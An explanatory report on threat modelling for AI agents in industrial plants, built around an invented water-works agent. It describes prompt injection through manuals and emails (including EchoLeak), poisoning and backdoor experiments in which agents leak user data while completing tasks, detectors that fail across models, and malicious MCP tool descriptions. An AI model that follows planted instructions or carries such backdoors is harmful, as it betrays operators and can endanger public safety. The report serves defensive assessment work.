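# Threat modelling for industrial AI agents

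## What an industrial AI agent is and what a threat model of it contains

An industrial AI agent is a software system built around a large language model (LLM) that reads plant data or documents and acts through tools in a physical operation, such as a factory, refinery or waterworks. An LLM is the kind of AI behind chatbots, which takes in text and generates text. A tool is a function the agent can call to read data or change something outside itself, such as a database query or a command that opens a maintenance ticket. A threat model is a structured account of what the system's owner wants to protect, from whom, how an attacker could reach it, and what the consequences would be.

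This report covers attacks on industrial AI agents. Attackers may also use AI, which a threat model includes among their capabilities, alongside skill, money and time.

### The plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, described in the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A sensor measures a quantity, such as the chlorine concentration in a pipe, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a pump motor, makes the correction. The cycle repeats continuously, taking from milliseconds to minutes each time.

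The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that drives valves, pumps and motors. An engineer writes its program, and the PLC repeats it until someone loads a new one. Operators watch and command many controllers, often across a whole region, through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. In one of NIST's examples, the control centre polls its field devices at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends them new setpoints when required. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that operators work from screens showing process graphics, alarms and trends. A database called a historian stores past readings. Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. Designers traditionally kept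 that system physically apart from ordinary control, though NIST notes that some newer products let the two communicate.

Office security prioritises the confidentiality and integrity of data. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality, mostly because a mistake in OT has physical effects. It can injure people, wreck equipment or pollute a river. Many processes also run continuously, and operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, so rebooting a misbehaving machine, as an office would, can itself cause such harm. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. OT equipment also lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, so much of it lacks encryption or even password protection.

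Confidentiality still matters, largely because stolen information can help an attacker do physical damage later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies point out in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that network diagrams, logic diagrams and safety documents remain useful to adversaries for years. An AI project that gathers operational data in one place also gives an intruder material for planning a more precise attack.

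### The agent's cycle

In an invented example, a town's water works runs an agent that reads pump manuals, work orders and sensor history. The agent can open a work order without approval. It can also propose a setpoint for chlorine dosing, which the operator accepts or rejects. A PLC keeps the dosing within fixed limits whatever the setpoint. The operator tells the agent that chlorine at the far end of the network has been low since Tuesday, and asks for a cause and a remedy.

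1. The request goes to the model together with a standing prompt, in which the developers have described the agent's role, its tools and its limits.
2. Software searches the document store and adds the best-matching passages: a page from the dosing pump's manual, two old work orders. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching passages from a document store and giving them to the model as material for its answer.
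3. The agent calls a tool that queries the historian for a week of chlorine and flow readings. The connection may use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources.
4. The model generates a plan. Perhaps the readings fit a worn pump diaphragm, so the plan is to have someone inspect the pump and to raise the dose in the meantime.
5. The model outputs a structured request to open a work order for that pump, and ordinary software carries it out. The new setpoint appears on the operator's screen as a proposal.
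6. The result of each call, an order number or an error message, comes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

Xia's doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), describes the same mechanism for automation in general. The prompt template is instruction and the plant context is data, but software joins them into a single input text before the model processes either. This matters a great deal for security because instruction and data are much harder to tell apart in that text than in the designer's diagram. The agent in Xia's design has no direct contact with the machines. A digital twin, a software model that stays synchronised with the physical system, supplies the plant's current state and a set of functions the agent may call. Engineers can add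 checks at that layer in conventional code.

Such checks are worth having because an LLM is less predictable than a PLC. Developers usually build some randomness into its output, as CISA notes, so the same input can produce different responses. One successful trial is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it would be for a PLC.

Liu, Xu and Polzer (2026), in *Agentic AI-enabled Semantic Commissioning of a Cognitive Digital Twin for Reconfigurable Manufacturing*, built most of this cycle in a laboratory machining cell with two robots and two conveyors. A camera identifies each machine, the agent extracts technical limits such as maximum payload from PDF manuals, and MCP tools connect it to live readings of the robots' joint positions and the conveyors' belt speeds. The agent can also send control signals back to the cell, such as to change a robot's feed rate or start a safety sequence.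 The system asks a person for help when the camera's identification is uncertain, but the paper describes no approval step before a control signal is sent. Liu, Xu and Polzer measured how well the camera recognised equipment and how long the set-up took (about two hours, against several weeks by hand), but they give no figures on whether the control signals were correct.

Most LLMs in industry operate further from the machinery. CISA sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a widely used ranking of plant systems from sensors and actuators at level 0, through PLCs at level 1 and SCADA at level 2, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Small predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The water-treatment agent also belongs at levels 4 and 5, and it can reach the lower levels only through the operator.

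### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

An agent that advises produces information or a recommendation and leaves any action to a person. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant uses language models to warn control-room operators of trouble before an alarm sounds. Its pilot warnings came 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average, according to NCNONLINE's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot*. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports five forecast events, with an average lead of 12 minutes, at one pilot site, a coking unit in TotalEnergies' refinery at Port Arthur, Texas. These are preliminary results from working plants, and neither article gives the number of false warnings. The chemicals company Usalco sells a water-treatment platform on which operators can model a change in chemical dose before they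 make it. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* describes the platform as decision support with a human in the loop.

Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent is an example of acting after approval. It writes PLC programs, designs operator screens and configures devices inside Siemens' engineering software. Siemens says that more than 100 companies in 19 countries use it. According to Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering*, the agent does the work from start to finish and then submits the results for human review and approval. It works on the engineering project, not on running equipment. But a PLC will later execute the logic it produces, so a careless review could put a faulty program into a controller that everyone downstream treats as reliable.

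The clearest industrial case of AI agents acting alone involves no language model. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several AI agents in control of the acid gas removal unit at the plant, which is in Saudi Arabia. The agents use reinforcement learning, meaning they learned a control strategy by trial and error, in this case in a plant simulator. Yokogawa then introduced them one subsection at a time and left the plant's safety functions and interlocks (rules that block dangerous actions) intact. Preliminary results show 10–15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use. So AI agents already run part of a working plant autonomously, but because these agents involve no language model, an attacker could not manipulate them by hiding instructions in a manual.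 The machining cell of Liu and colleagues is exposed to that attack, but it is in a laboratory.

*Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), a paper from an engineering firm, places most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which agents monitor and notify and people decide. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, also describes current applications as early-stage and often dependent on predefined workflows. CISA says that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, and that owners should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before an operator notices it.

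A system that only advises operators can quickly become one that acts on the plant, though, because a single new connection to the control system is enough. At Evonik's chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp, AI-based process models (again not language models) recommend operating conditions, which operators review before making changes. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that the company is also developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system.

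Ren and colleagues grade industrial agents on five levels: tool assistance, task execution, scenario expertise, cross-process autonomy and self-evolution. Their scale measures how complex a job the agent can handle, but a threat model needs to specify which tool calls take effect before a person has seen them. This can differ between tools within one agent. For example, the water-treatment agent acts alone on work orders but needs approval to change a setpoint. Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, which presents the views of the vendor Xylem Vue, describes a similar split, with utilities defining which critical decisions require human validation.

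The value of approval also depends on what the approver knows independently of the agent. If the operator knows about the chlorine problem only from the agent's summary, clicking "accept" adds very little. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. The agencies want staff to learn to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

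### The parts of a threat model

A threat model starts with the assets to be protected. In a plant, these are physical things (safe water, working pumps, uninterrupted supply) and whatever those depend on, such as setpoints, alarm thresholds, accurate manuals and the operator's understanding of what is happening. The agent's access rights are also assets, because whoever controls the agent also has them.

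A threat model also covers the adversaries and their access. NIST's list of threat sources includes hostile governments, terrorist groups, malicious intruders and disgruntled employees. For an agent, it is often more useful to ask what each of them can write to. If a utility's agent retrieves a pump supplier's manuals, a clerk at that supplier can add text to the model's input without ever having logged in to the utility's network. NIST also counts human error and natural disasters as threat sources, and a threat model for an agent likewise needs to include failures that no adversary causes.

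Entry points are where text, data or software enters the system. Ordinary operational technology already has network ports and remote-access links. An agent adds documents, free-text fields, stored readings, tool descriptions, model updates and, where several agents work together, the messages between them. The threats to assess are supply-chain compromise, poisoned retrieval, prompt injection, drift and attacks on coordination between agents.

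A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that the owner trusts to different degrees. The IEC 62443 standards for industrial security use a similar idea to divide a plant into zones. For the boundary between the plant and an AI system, CISA recommends that the OT network push data out, so that the AI system has no standing access to the plant. An intruder who takes over the agent then has no open connection back into it. A person still carries the agent's recommendations across the boundary.

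The last part of a threat model is consequences. The incidents NIST lists include unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds, interference with safety systems, and false information that leads operators to take the wrong action. For an agent that mostly advises, false information is the main concern. Chlorine dosing leaves a narrow margin for error in either direction. Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), a company research post about control in simulated water networks, explains that too little chlorine lets harmful microorganisms persist, and too much creates by-products linked to cancers and cardiovascular disease. The concentration at a tap also depends on earlier decisions elsewhere in the network, so the effects of a bad dose may appear later and far from where it was added.

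For the water-treatment agent, the threat model comes out roughly as follows.

| Asset | Adversary and access | Entry point | Trust boundary | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chlorine dose | Insider or intruder who can alter stored readings | Sensor history | OT network to business network | Proposed dose fits false readings; PLC limits cap the error |
| Working pumps | Someone who can edit a manual, at the supplier or in the document store | Pump manuals | Supplier to utility | Wrong maintenance advice, pump damage, loss of supply |
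| Repair schedule | Contractor with an account in the maintenance system | Free text in work orders | Contractor to agent | False or missing work orders, late repairs |
| Operator's picture of the plant | Anyone who can influence what the agent reads | Explanation that comes with a proposal | Agent to operator | Operator approves a harmful setpoint or dismisses a real alarm |
| The agent and its access rights | Intruder at a vendor who controls an update | Model, tool or software update | Vendor to utility | Any of the above, or loss of the agent |

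In the first row, the PLC's limits prevent a gross overdose, but they don't ensure that a setpoint inside the permitted band is right for today's water. If conditions call for a dose near the top of the band, a setpoint near the bottom passes the check and leaves the water under-disinfected. Only the operator can stop that proposal from reaching the pump. If the utility later lets the agent write the setpoint directly to save time on night shifts, the fourth row's boundary disappears and a false reading can alter the dose without human review, even though no entry point has changed and no adversary has gained any access. CISA advises owners to update their threat models regularly with AI-specific attacks, and a change in what the agent may do without approval is an equally good reason to revisit the table.

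## Which threat categories to assess, and how published lists divide them

The threat model for the water works lists entry points specific to that plant: its manuals, work orders, sensor history and updates. An assessor also needs general categories to notice entry points missing from such a list. Five are enough to start with, distinguished by where the threat enters and what it changes.

- Supply-chain compromise enters before or while the agent's operator obtains a component. It changes the component itself, which may be a model, a dataset, a tool or other software.
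- Retrieval poisoning enters through stored content, such as the document store or the agent's memory. It changes the facts the agent works from.
- Prompt injection enters through text the model reads. It changes what the agent is trying to do, because the model follows the attacker's instructions.
- Drift needs no attacker. The plant, the data, the model or the agent's behaviour changes over time, until an earlier assessment no longer holds.
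- A coordination attack enters through the messages, shared memory or trust between agents. It changes what one agent accepts from another.

The five categories are not defined by a single principle. Supply-chain compromise is defined by when the attack happens, retrieval poisoning by where it happens, and prompt injection by what it does, while drift covers failures nobody intended. Some cases will therefore fall into two categories.

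### Five versions of one pump manual

Suppose the manual for the water works' dosing pump tells staff to replace the diaphragm after 4,000 running hours.

Suppose an intruder at the manufacturer changes the figure in the manual to 8,000 hours, and the utility downloads the manual from the usual site. This is supply-chain compromise because the file was altered before the utility received it. When the agent retrieves the page and plans around the false figure, it is also retrieval poisoning. *SoK* (2026), a review of the attack surface of tool-using agents, also lists retrieval documents as targets of supply-chain attacks. The assessor should record both categories, since a utility can fully secure its own document store and still index a false manual.

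If someone with write access to the store changes the figure there, this is retrieval poisoning alone. The manufacturer's copy is still correct, so comparing the two copies reveals the change.

In another version the figure is right, but the manual contains a prompt injection, an added instruction for any AI system that reads it to close all open work orders for this pump. Injection can be hard to distinguish from poisoning in manuals because they consist largely of instructions, such as "replace the diaphragm after 8,000 hours", which is meant for a technician. A useful test is to imagine that the model treats the added sentence purely as information about the pump. The case is poisoning if the model's advice would still be wrong, and injection if harm follows only when the model follows the sentence as an instruction. The test does not settle every case. "Maintenance systems should close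 open orders after a firmware update" could be a false statement about normal practice or a command, and the assessor should record it as both.

The manual may also be genuine but out of date. If the utility fitted a different diaphragm last year, one that lasts 2,000 hours, and nobody replaced the file, the problem is drift. If an attacker put the old edition back, the store would contain the same file, but the problem would be retrieval poisoning. An assessor can distinguish the two only by checking the store's change history.

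Finally, a document agent reads the correct page but reports a false figure, 8,000 hours, to a planning agent. This is a coordination attack if an attacker controls the document agent or altered its message. If the document agent made a mistake, there was no attack, even though the planning agent still accepts the figure. If the page had instead been poisoned and the document agent reported it accurately, the false figure would have entered through retrieval, and the message would only have passed it on.

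### Recording a case that fits twice

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes hidden behaviour in a model's weights, planted content in memory or a document store, tampered tool descriptions and settings, and injected text that acts once and leaves nothing behind. These labels matter because all four attacks can produce the same series of tool calls in a log, but investigators need different evidence for each, and the repairs differ. If a work order for the pump disappears because of a sentence planted in the document store, replacing the model won't help.

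*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for recording threats. It tags each threat with the part of the system it affects, the trust boundary involved, the security property it violates and the kind of agent system on which researchers have tested it. Each tag can have several values, so a borderline threat doesn't have to be forced into one category. The scheme deliberately leaves out the order of events, but a plant's assessment should include it, because a check that comes after a harmful step cannot prevent that step.

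For the pump manual, the record could look like this.

| Version of the manual | First change | What the agent gets wrong | Categories | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False from the vendor | Manufacturer's file | A fact | Supply-chain compromise and retrieval poisoning | Manufacturer's release records; an earlier edition |
| False value in the store | Utility's copy | A fact | Retrieval poisoning | Store's change history; manufacturer's copy |
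| Instruction to the agent | Either copy | Its task | Prompt injection; also supply-chain compromise if the vendor's copy contains it | The text itself; tool calls nobody requested |
| Genuine but out of date | The pump | A fact | Drift | Equipment records |
| Misreported by another agent | Message between agents | A fact | Coordination attack; also retrieval poisoning if the reporting agent read a poisoned page | Message log, compared with the page |

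Each case gets one row, even if it falls into several categories, so that it counts once in the totals. Each category in the row needs its own control. It also helps to record the date of the first change and the date it took effect. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by the delay between these events, which can be zero, last for one session, span several sessions or have no limit. For example, a manual that someone altered in March may have no effect until the pump wears out in September. When an attacker plants something in memory in one session and it takes effect in another, neither session's log contains both events.

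### How published lists divide the same ground

*Agentic AI* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, names 17 threats, T1 to T17. Prompt injection has no entry of its own because OWASP covers it in a separate top ten for LLM applications, but its effects on agents appear under tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6), among others. Poisoned document stores also belong to the LLM list, while poisoning of an agent's memory is T1. Four entries concern systems of several agents: poisoned communication, rogue agents, human attacks on multi-agent systems, and abuse of the protocols that connect agents. Cascading hallucinations (T5) also covers such systems, including the case where one agent invents a false diaphragm figure and others repeat it. Supply-chain compromise is T17, although the accompanying text still describes it as no new threat. Drift has no entry, so an assessor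 could work through all 17 threats without checking that the manual still matches the pump.

OWASP also has a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications: goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. In the conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Schneider applies this list to a poisoned document in an office knowledge assistant. The document counts as memory and context poisoning when the assistant ingests it, as goal hijack when its text joins the prompt, and as exploitation of human trust when the answer reaches a user. This one attack falls under three of the ten entries, so an assessor who switched to OWASP's categories would still find attacks that fit more than one.

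In 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on agentic AI with CISA and other agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It has five risk categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Most of these are weaknesses in the system rather than actions by an attacker. In one hypothetical scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems and contracts. An intruder compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains enough access to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies classify this as a privilege risk. If the intruder tampered with the tool at its vendor, it is also a supply-chain compromise. Both labels are useful, because the buyer needs to know which component to check and the system's owner needs to know why a minor tool could do so much damage. The agencies wrote the guidance for IT environments,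 and it mentions drift only as one of the things to monitor.

*SoK* has the academic scheme closest to the five, with six attack routes: prompts, retrieval, tools, memory, multiple agents and the supply chain. It too omits drift. Chu objects to sorting threats by type of attack because the type does not show a designer where to put a control. For example, Chu compares a mail tool that leaked messages by blind copy with a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that let a project file run code. An OWASP list puts both under insecure plugins, but the mail tool needed checks on the component's origin, while Copilot needed to isolate what its tools return. Chu instead sorts threats by seven layers, from the foundation model up to governance.

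The objection also applies to the five categories. "Supply-chain compromise" covers both a model with hidden behaviour and a tampered connector, which need different checks, so the record must also name the component. Chu's stronger claim, that a control at one layer cannot stop an attack at another, is less useful in practice because it follows almost directly from the assumption that layers share no data. In a working agent, the retrieved page and the tool's output end up in the same text, where one filter may check both.

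| Category | OWASP's 17 threats | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Chu | Baek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain compromise | T17 | Structure; design and configuration | Ecosystem layer; foundation layer for models | Compromised components, installers and updates |
| Retrieval poisoning | T1 for memory; document stores in the LLM list | No separate heading | Memory layer | Knowledge and memory poisoning |
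| Prompt injection | Effects under T2 and T6 | Behaviour | Mainly tool layer | Instruction hijacking |
| Drift | None | Monitoring only | A time class of its own | A result of manipulated memory |
| Coordination attack | T12, T13, T14, T16 | Structure; privilege | Coordination layer | Several families between agents |

A taxonomy may list a threat that no one has tested. Baek and colleagues describe 32 threat families, but only six of the 22 attack studies with public materials that they examined concerned several agents working together. The other 16 concerned single agents. Chu reports 144 classifications from 116 papers, all coded by one person, and only 9 were for slow or dormant threats to coordination, the ecosystem or governance.

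### What the five leave out

An attacker who steals the agent's credentials does not need to deceive the model. OWASP notes that a stolen agent identity can give long-term access that bypasses the conversation and its safeguards. At the water works, a thief with the agent's access token could open false work orders without involving the model. The assessment needs a row for the token, listing every system that accepts it.

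Excessive privilege makes all five categories worse, so every row should include the most that the agent's present rights would allow if the attack succeeded. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a software-update agent has broad write access. An employee without such access asks it to install a patch and also to clear the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights for them.

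Resource exhaustion means keeping the agent so busy, for instance by making it replan endlessly, that it stops being useful. In an office this wastes money and time. For a plant, the assessor should add a row for loss of the agent and state how long operators could manage without it, including during a disturbance, when they are most likely to want its help.

Falsified sensor data is harder to categorise. A false chlorine reading in the historian resembles retrieval poisoning, since the agent fetches it and relies on it. But if it was falsified at the instrument, it also misleads the PLC and the operator, and the historian's change log shows nothing wrong. Baek and colleagues put manipulated observations and attacks with physical effects in separate families. They also treat physical safety as a separate property, because an action can be authorised and still be unsafe. The record should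 state whether the reading was falsified at the instrument, on the network or in the historian, and which independent measurement would contradict it.

OWASP's list also includes attacks that overwhelm human approvers, and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. Both undermine controls that every other row depends on. An assessor can test for them by asking what happens to the operator's judgement when fifty proposals arrive in an hour, and whether anyone could reconstruct next month why the dose changed.

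### Attacks whose every step is permitted

Even a complete list of categories can miss threats if the assessor applies it to one component at a time. The usual tool for this component-by-component review is STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that no record can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The assessor draws a diagram of the system's components and data flows, then considers all six categories for each.

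Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, argues that this can miss attacks on agents. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A component-by-component review looks for parts that are faulty on their own.
2. In an office assistant, every part can pass. Access to the mailbox is restricted, retrieval filters its inputs, only authorised users reach the model, and each tool has a permission check.
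3. An attacker can succeed using only operations that these parts permit, without forging a login or altering any software.
4. The harm comes from the sequence. A stranger's text enters, survives until a later task, changes the plan and steers a permitted tool.
5. A review with one entry per part has no place to record a sequence.
6. The reviewer can therefore approve every part and miss the attack.

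Schneider's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public material but did not reproduce it. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary request to the human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions. It placed confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image without the employee clicking anything, and that request carried the details to the attacker. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that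 anyone had exploited it.

The third premise is only partly true of this case. Microsoft had three safeguards against the attack, and each failed. A classifier for injected instructions let the email through, a filter for outside links missed one form of link, and a rule about where images could load from allowed a Microsoft service that could relay the request. At least the link filter and the relay look like ordinary defects, which a careful review of those components might have caught. It is harder to find the design flaw by reviewing one component at a time, because the flaw was that Microsoft let Copilot read a stranger's email and internal files together to answer one question.

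One simple reply, which Schneider accepts, is to apply STRIDE to the whole attack path. The route from the incoming email to the outgoing request, taken as one unit, is clearly information disclosure. It is also elevation of privilege, because a stranger with no account can use an employee's read access. The six categories were adequate, but the reviewer had applied them to pieces that were too small. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call component-level analysis insufficient and recommend STPA-Sec, the security version of a safety-engineering method that examines how parts interact.

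Reviewing paths takes more work than reviewing parts, because a system has many more paths and someone has to think of each one. It also encourages speculation. Matsuoka warns that demonstrating each step in separate experiments is not the same as observing the whole attack, so the assessor should note which steps researchers have demonstrated, and in what setting.

EchoLeak concerned data in an office product, but a similar path through the water works could affect the water supply. Suppose the pump manual overstates how much chlorine the pump delivers per stroke, so the agent proposes too low a setpoint. The supplier is allowed to update its manuals, the store to index them, the agent to propose a setpoint, and the operator to accept it, and the PLC takes any value within its band. A clerk at the pump supplier can therefore influence the town's chlorine dose, which becomes obvious only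 when the assessor considers elevation of privilege for the whole path.

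## Supply-chain compromise of models, tools and components

The clerk at the pump supplier is one of many outsiders whose work reaches the water works' agent. The utility probably built little of the agent itself. It downloaded or rented a model, installed software that strangers maintain, and connected tools from several vendors. Any of these suppliers, or anyone who breaks into their systems, could tamper with a component before the utility obtains it.

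Conventional software has the same weakness, but developers can usually list its components before anyone runs it. *SoK* points out that an agent also acquires components while it works. It may choose a tool because the tool's description resembles the task, or install a package because a web page recommends it. A plant can avoid much of this risk by giving the agent a fixed set of tools and no permission to install anything, but those tools still come from suppliers that could be compromised.

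| Component | Role in the agent | Who could tamper with it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's output | Developer's staff; anyone who republishes the model under a trusted-looking name | During training or before download |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples that adapt the model to its job | Data vendor; owner of any website or tool that supplies examples | Before the model is adapted |
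| Software packages | Run the agent's cycle and its connections | Package maintainer, or someone with the maintainer's password | At every installation or update |
| Prompt templates | Standing instructions | Staff of the utility or its integrator; intruder in their files | At any time, often without a software release |
| Tool servers | Offer functions to the agent, often through MCP | Server's operator | Before installation, and afterwards if the server can change |
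| Skill files | Written procedures, sometimes with scripts, for particular jobs | Author or marketplace | Before installation or at an update |
| Vendor updates | Replace any of the above | Anyone who controls the vendor's release process | Throughout the agent's life |

A single listed package can bring in many unlisted ones, because installing a package usually installs its dependencies too. Common package managers let these dependencies run code during installation. *SoK* notes that a malicious dependency can therefore act before the agent calls the tool that needs it.

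### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger and a harmful action. The trigger can be any pattern in the model's input, such as a phrase. The attacker mixes ordinary training examples with examples in which the harmful action follows the trigger. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit both kinds of example. If the attack works, the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and takes the harmful action on most inputs that contain it.

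Acceptance tests miss backdoors because the test cases don't contain the trigger. Suppose the water works tests its agent on 500 old maintenance cases, and the trigger is a reference code that the attacker will later put in a service bulletin. None of the 500 cases contains the code, so a backdoored agent gets the same score as a clean one. Another 5,000 old cases wouldn't help, because they wouldn't contain the code either, and the tester would have to guess it to set off the backdoor.

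In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how much tampering it takes to create a backdoor. They fine-tuned small open models, which means training existing models further for a particular job, on traces of what an agent saw and did. The tasks came from τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve simulated shop or airline customers, and WebArena, in which it navigates imitation websites. The harmful action was to send the user's data or goal to the attacker's server. Neither setting resembles an industrial plant, but industrial agents can be trained the same way.

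In the first experiment, the attacker supplied some of the training data. With 40 poisoned traces added to about 4,000 clean ones from the shop, the backdoor never worked. With 80 it worked in 1% of test tasks, and with 100 it worked in 97%. On the websites, 454 poisoned steps (1% of the data) made the backdoor work 99% of the time. The compromised agents did their ordinary tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so their owner could not have detected the backdoor from the performance figures.

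In the second experiment, Boisvert and colleagues took backdoored models and trained them further on clean data, as a company might after downloading a model. After thousands of clean examples, the attack still worked in more than 90% of airline tasks and in all the web tasks. They had poisoned a quarter to half of the starting models' training data, so a weaker backdoor might fade sooner. They also used reinforcement learning to reward a shop agent for completing tasks, after poisoning only 5% of its training data. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, and the attack's success rate stayed above 99%. The agent could leak a customer's data and still complete the order, so leaking never reduced its reward.

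In the third experiment, the attacker poisoned the training data without editing the dataset directly. Developers often produce traces by letting a strong "teacher" model work unsupervised and recording what it does. The researchers hid an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, the teacher followed it, and the recording became training data for a smaller model. After training, the smaller model followed the same instruction in 100% of shop tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41%. The trigger was the hidden instruction itself, so the training had made the model far more susceptible to one particular prompt injection. If an integrator trains an agent on traces recorded in a plant's maintenance system, anyone who can write to that system could try the same attack.

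Screening the data helped little. Boisvert and colleagues ran four guard models (AI filters for harmful content) over the directly poisoned data, and none caught more than 8% of it. The filter that caught the most also flagged 52% of the clean shop traces, because they contained addresses and card numbers. The best result was on the web data from the third experiment, where one filter caught 69% of the poisoned steps with no false alarms. It still missed more than 225 poisoned steps, the number at which the web attack had begun to work in the first experiment. Another defence, which looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, flagged every attack but also 97% to 100% of harmless tasks. It needs a sample of normal work for comparison, and the researchers' samples did not match the agents' tasks well enough.

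These results all concern leaks, which an agent can carry out alongside its normal work. When the researchers instead trained a web agent to go to the attacker's site, the attack worked in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of them, which an owner would soon notice. The experiments did not include a backdoor that slightly altered a proposed setpoint. Such a backdoor would probably be more like a leak, since the agent would still produce a plausible proposal.

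### Whether a detector for one model works on another

An owner who cannot find a backdoor in the model or its data could monitor the agent's behaviour. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) uses 1,198 traces from six LLMs doing tasks such as web research, data analysis and coding. Half the traces contained an attack, either malicious examples planted in the agent's instructions or a tool altered to copy data. None involved tampered weights. A classifier learned to tell attacked traces from clean ones using 51 measurements of each trace, such as the delay between steps, the order of tool calls and the size of outputs.

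On average, a detector trained on traces from one model correctly classified 92.7% of that model's traces but only 49.2% of traces from other models, which is no better than chance. Several timing measurements were among those that varied most between models, though some of that variation may come from the providers' servers. A single detector trained on all six models reached 89.8% accuracy, and adding the name of the model behind each trace raised this only to 90.6%.

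Even at this accuracy, the detector would be a burden in daily use. Sanna estimates that in 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them attacked, it would miss about 7 attacks and raise about 700 false alarms. Only about one alarm in nine would be real. Sanna also recommends retraining the detector after every major model update, so a plant can't rely on its old detector to check a vendor's new model.

### Misleading descriptions and tools that change

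An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool in ordinary language. These descriptions become part of the model's input, and the model uses them to decide which tool to call and how. Suppose the water works connects a weather service, because heavy rain changes the river water it treats. The service's code only returns forecasts, so a code scanner finds nothing wrong. However, its description also states that chlorine readings run high in wet weather and that the agent should lower them by a tenth before using them. The agent then proposes too high a chlorine dose, although the historian's data are correct. This can happen without the agent calling the weather tool, because the description is already in its input.

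Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, call this a puppet attack, because one server's description steers the agent's use of another, trusted server. They tried it 30 times on each of five models, with examples from personal computing such as cryptocurrency transfers, and it succeeded in 52% of attempts. GPT-4o refused every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 27 of 30 attempts. Descriptions that corrupted the use of their own tool, for instance by making the model report a price 10% too low, succeeded in 64% of attempts. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones aren't necessarily safer, since within this small group the models that were better at using tools were generally easier to attack.

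Someone must first install the malicious server. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to three public marketplaces, and all three listed it. One labelled it safe to use, although the server's documentation described it as a simulation of malicious behaviour. The server did nothing harmful, so a code scanner had little to find, but a person who read the documentation would have questioned it. The researchers also asked 20 people to pick servers for a travel planner from a mock marketplace where 4 of the 13 servers were malicious. Fifteen people chose at least one malicious server. When the researchers told participants that there were four, one person identified them all and eight identified none. Most participants were students, researchers or software developers. A utility's engineers might check more carefully, but they may know less about MCP.

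A server can also turn malicious after approval, which Song and colleagues call a rug pull. MCP lets a server change its tool descriptions after installation. Some common launch commands also download the server's package each time they run, so a new version can arrive without anyone at the utility installing it. For example, an engineer could approve the weather service in March, and the service's operator could add the sentence about chlorine in June. Song and colleagues did not test rug pulls separately because the attack works like the others once the description has changed.

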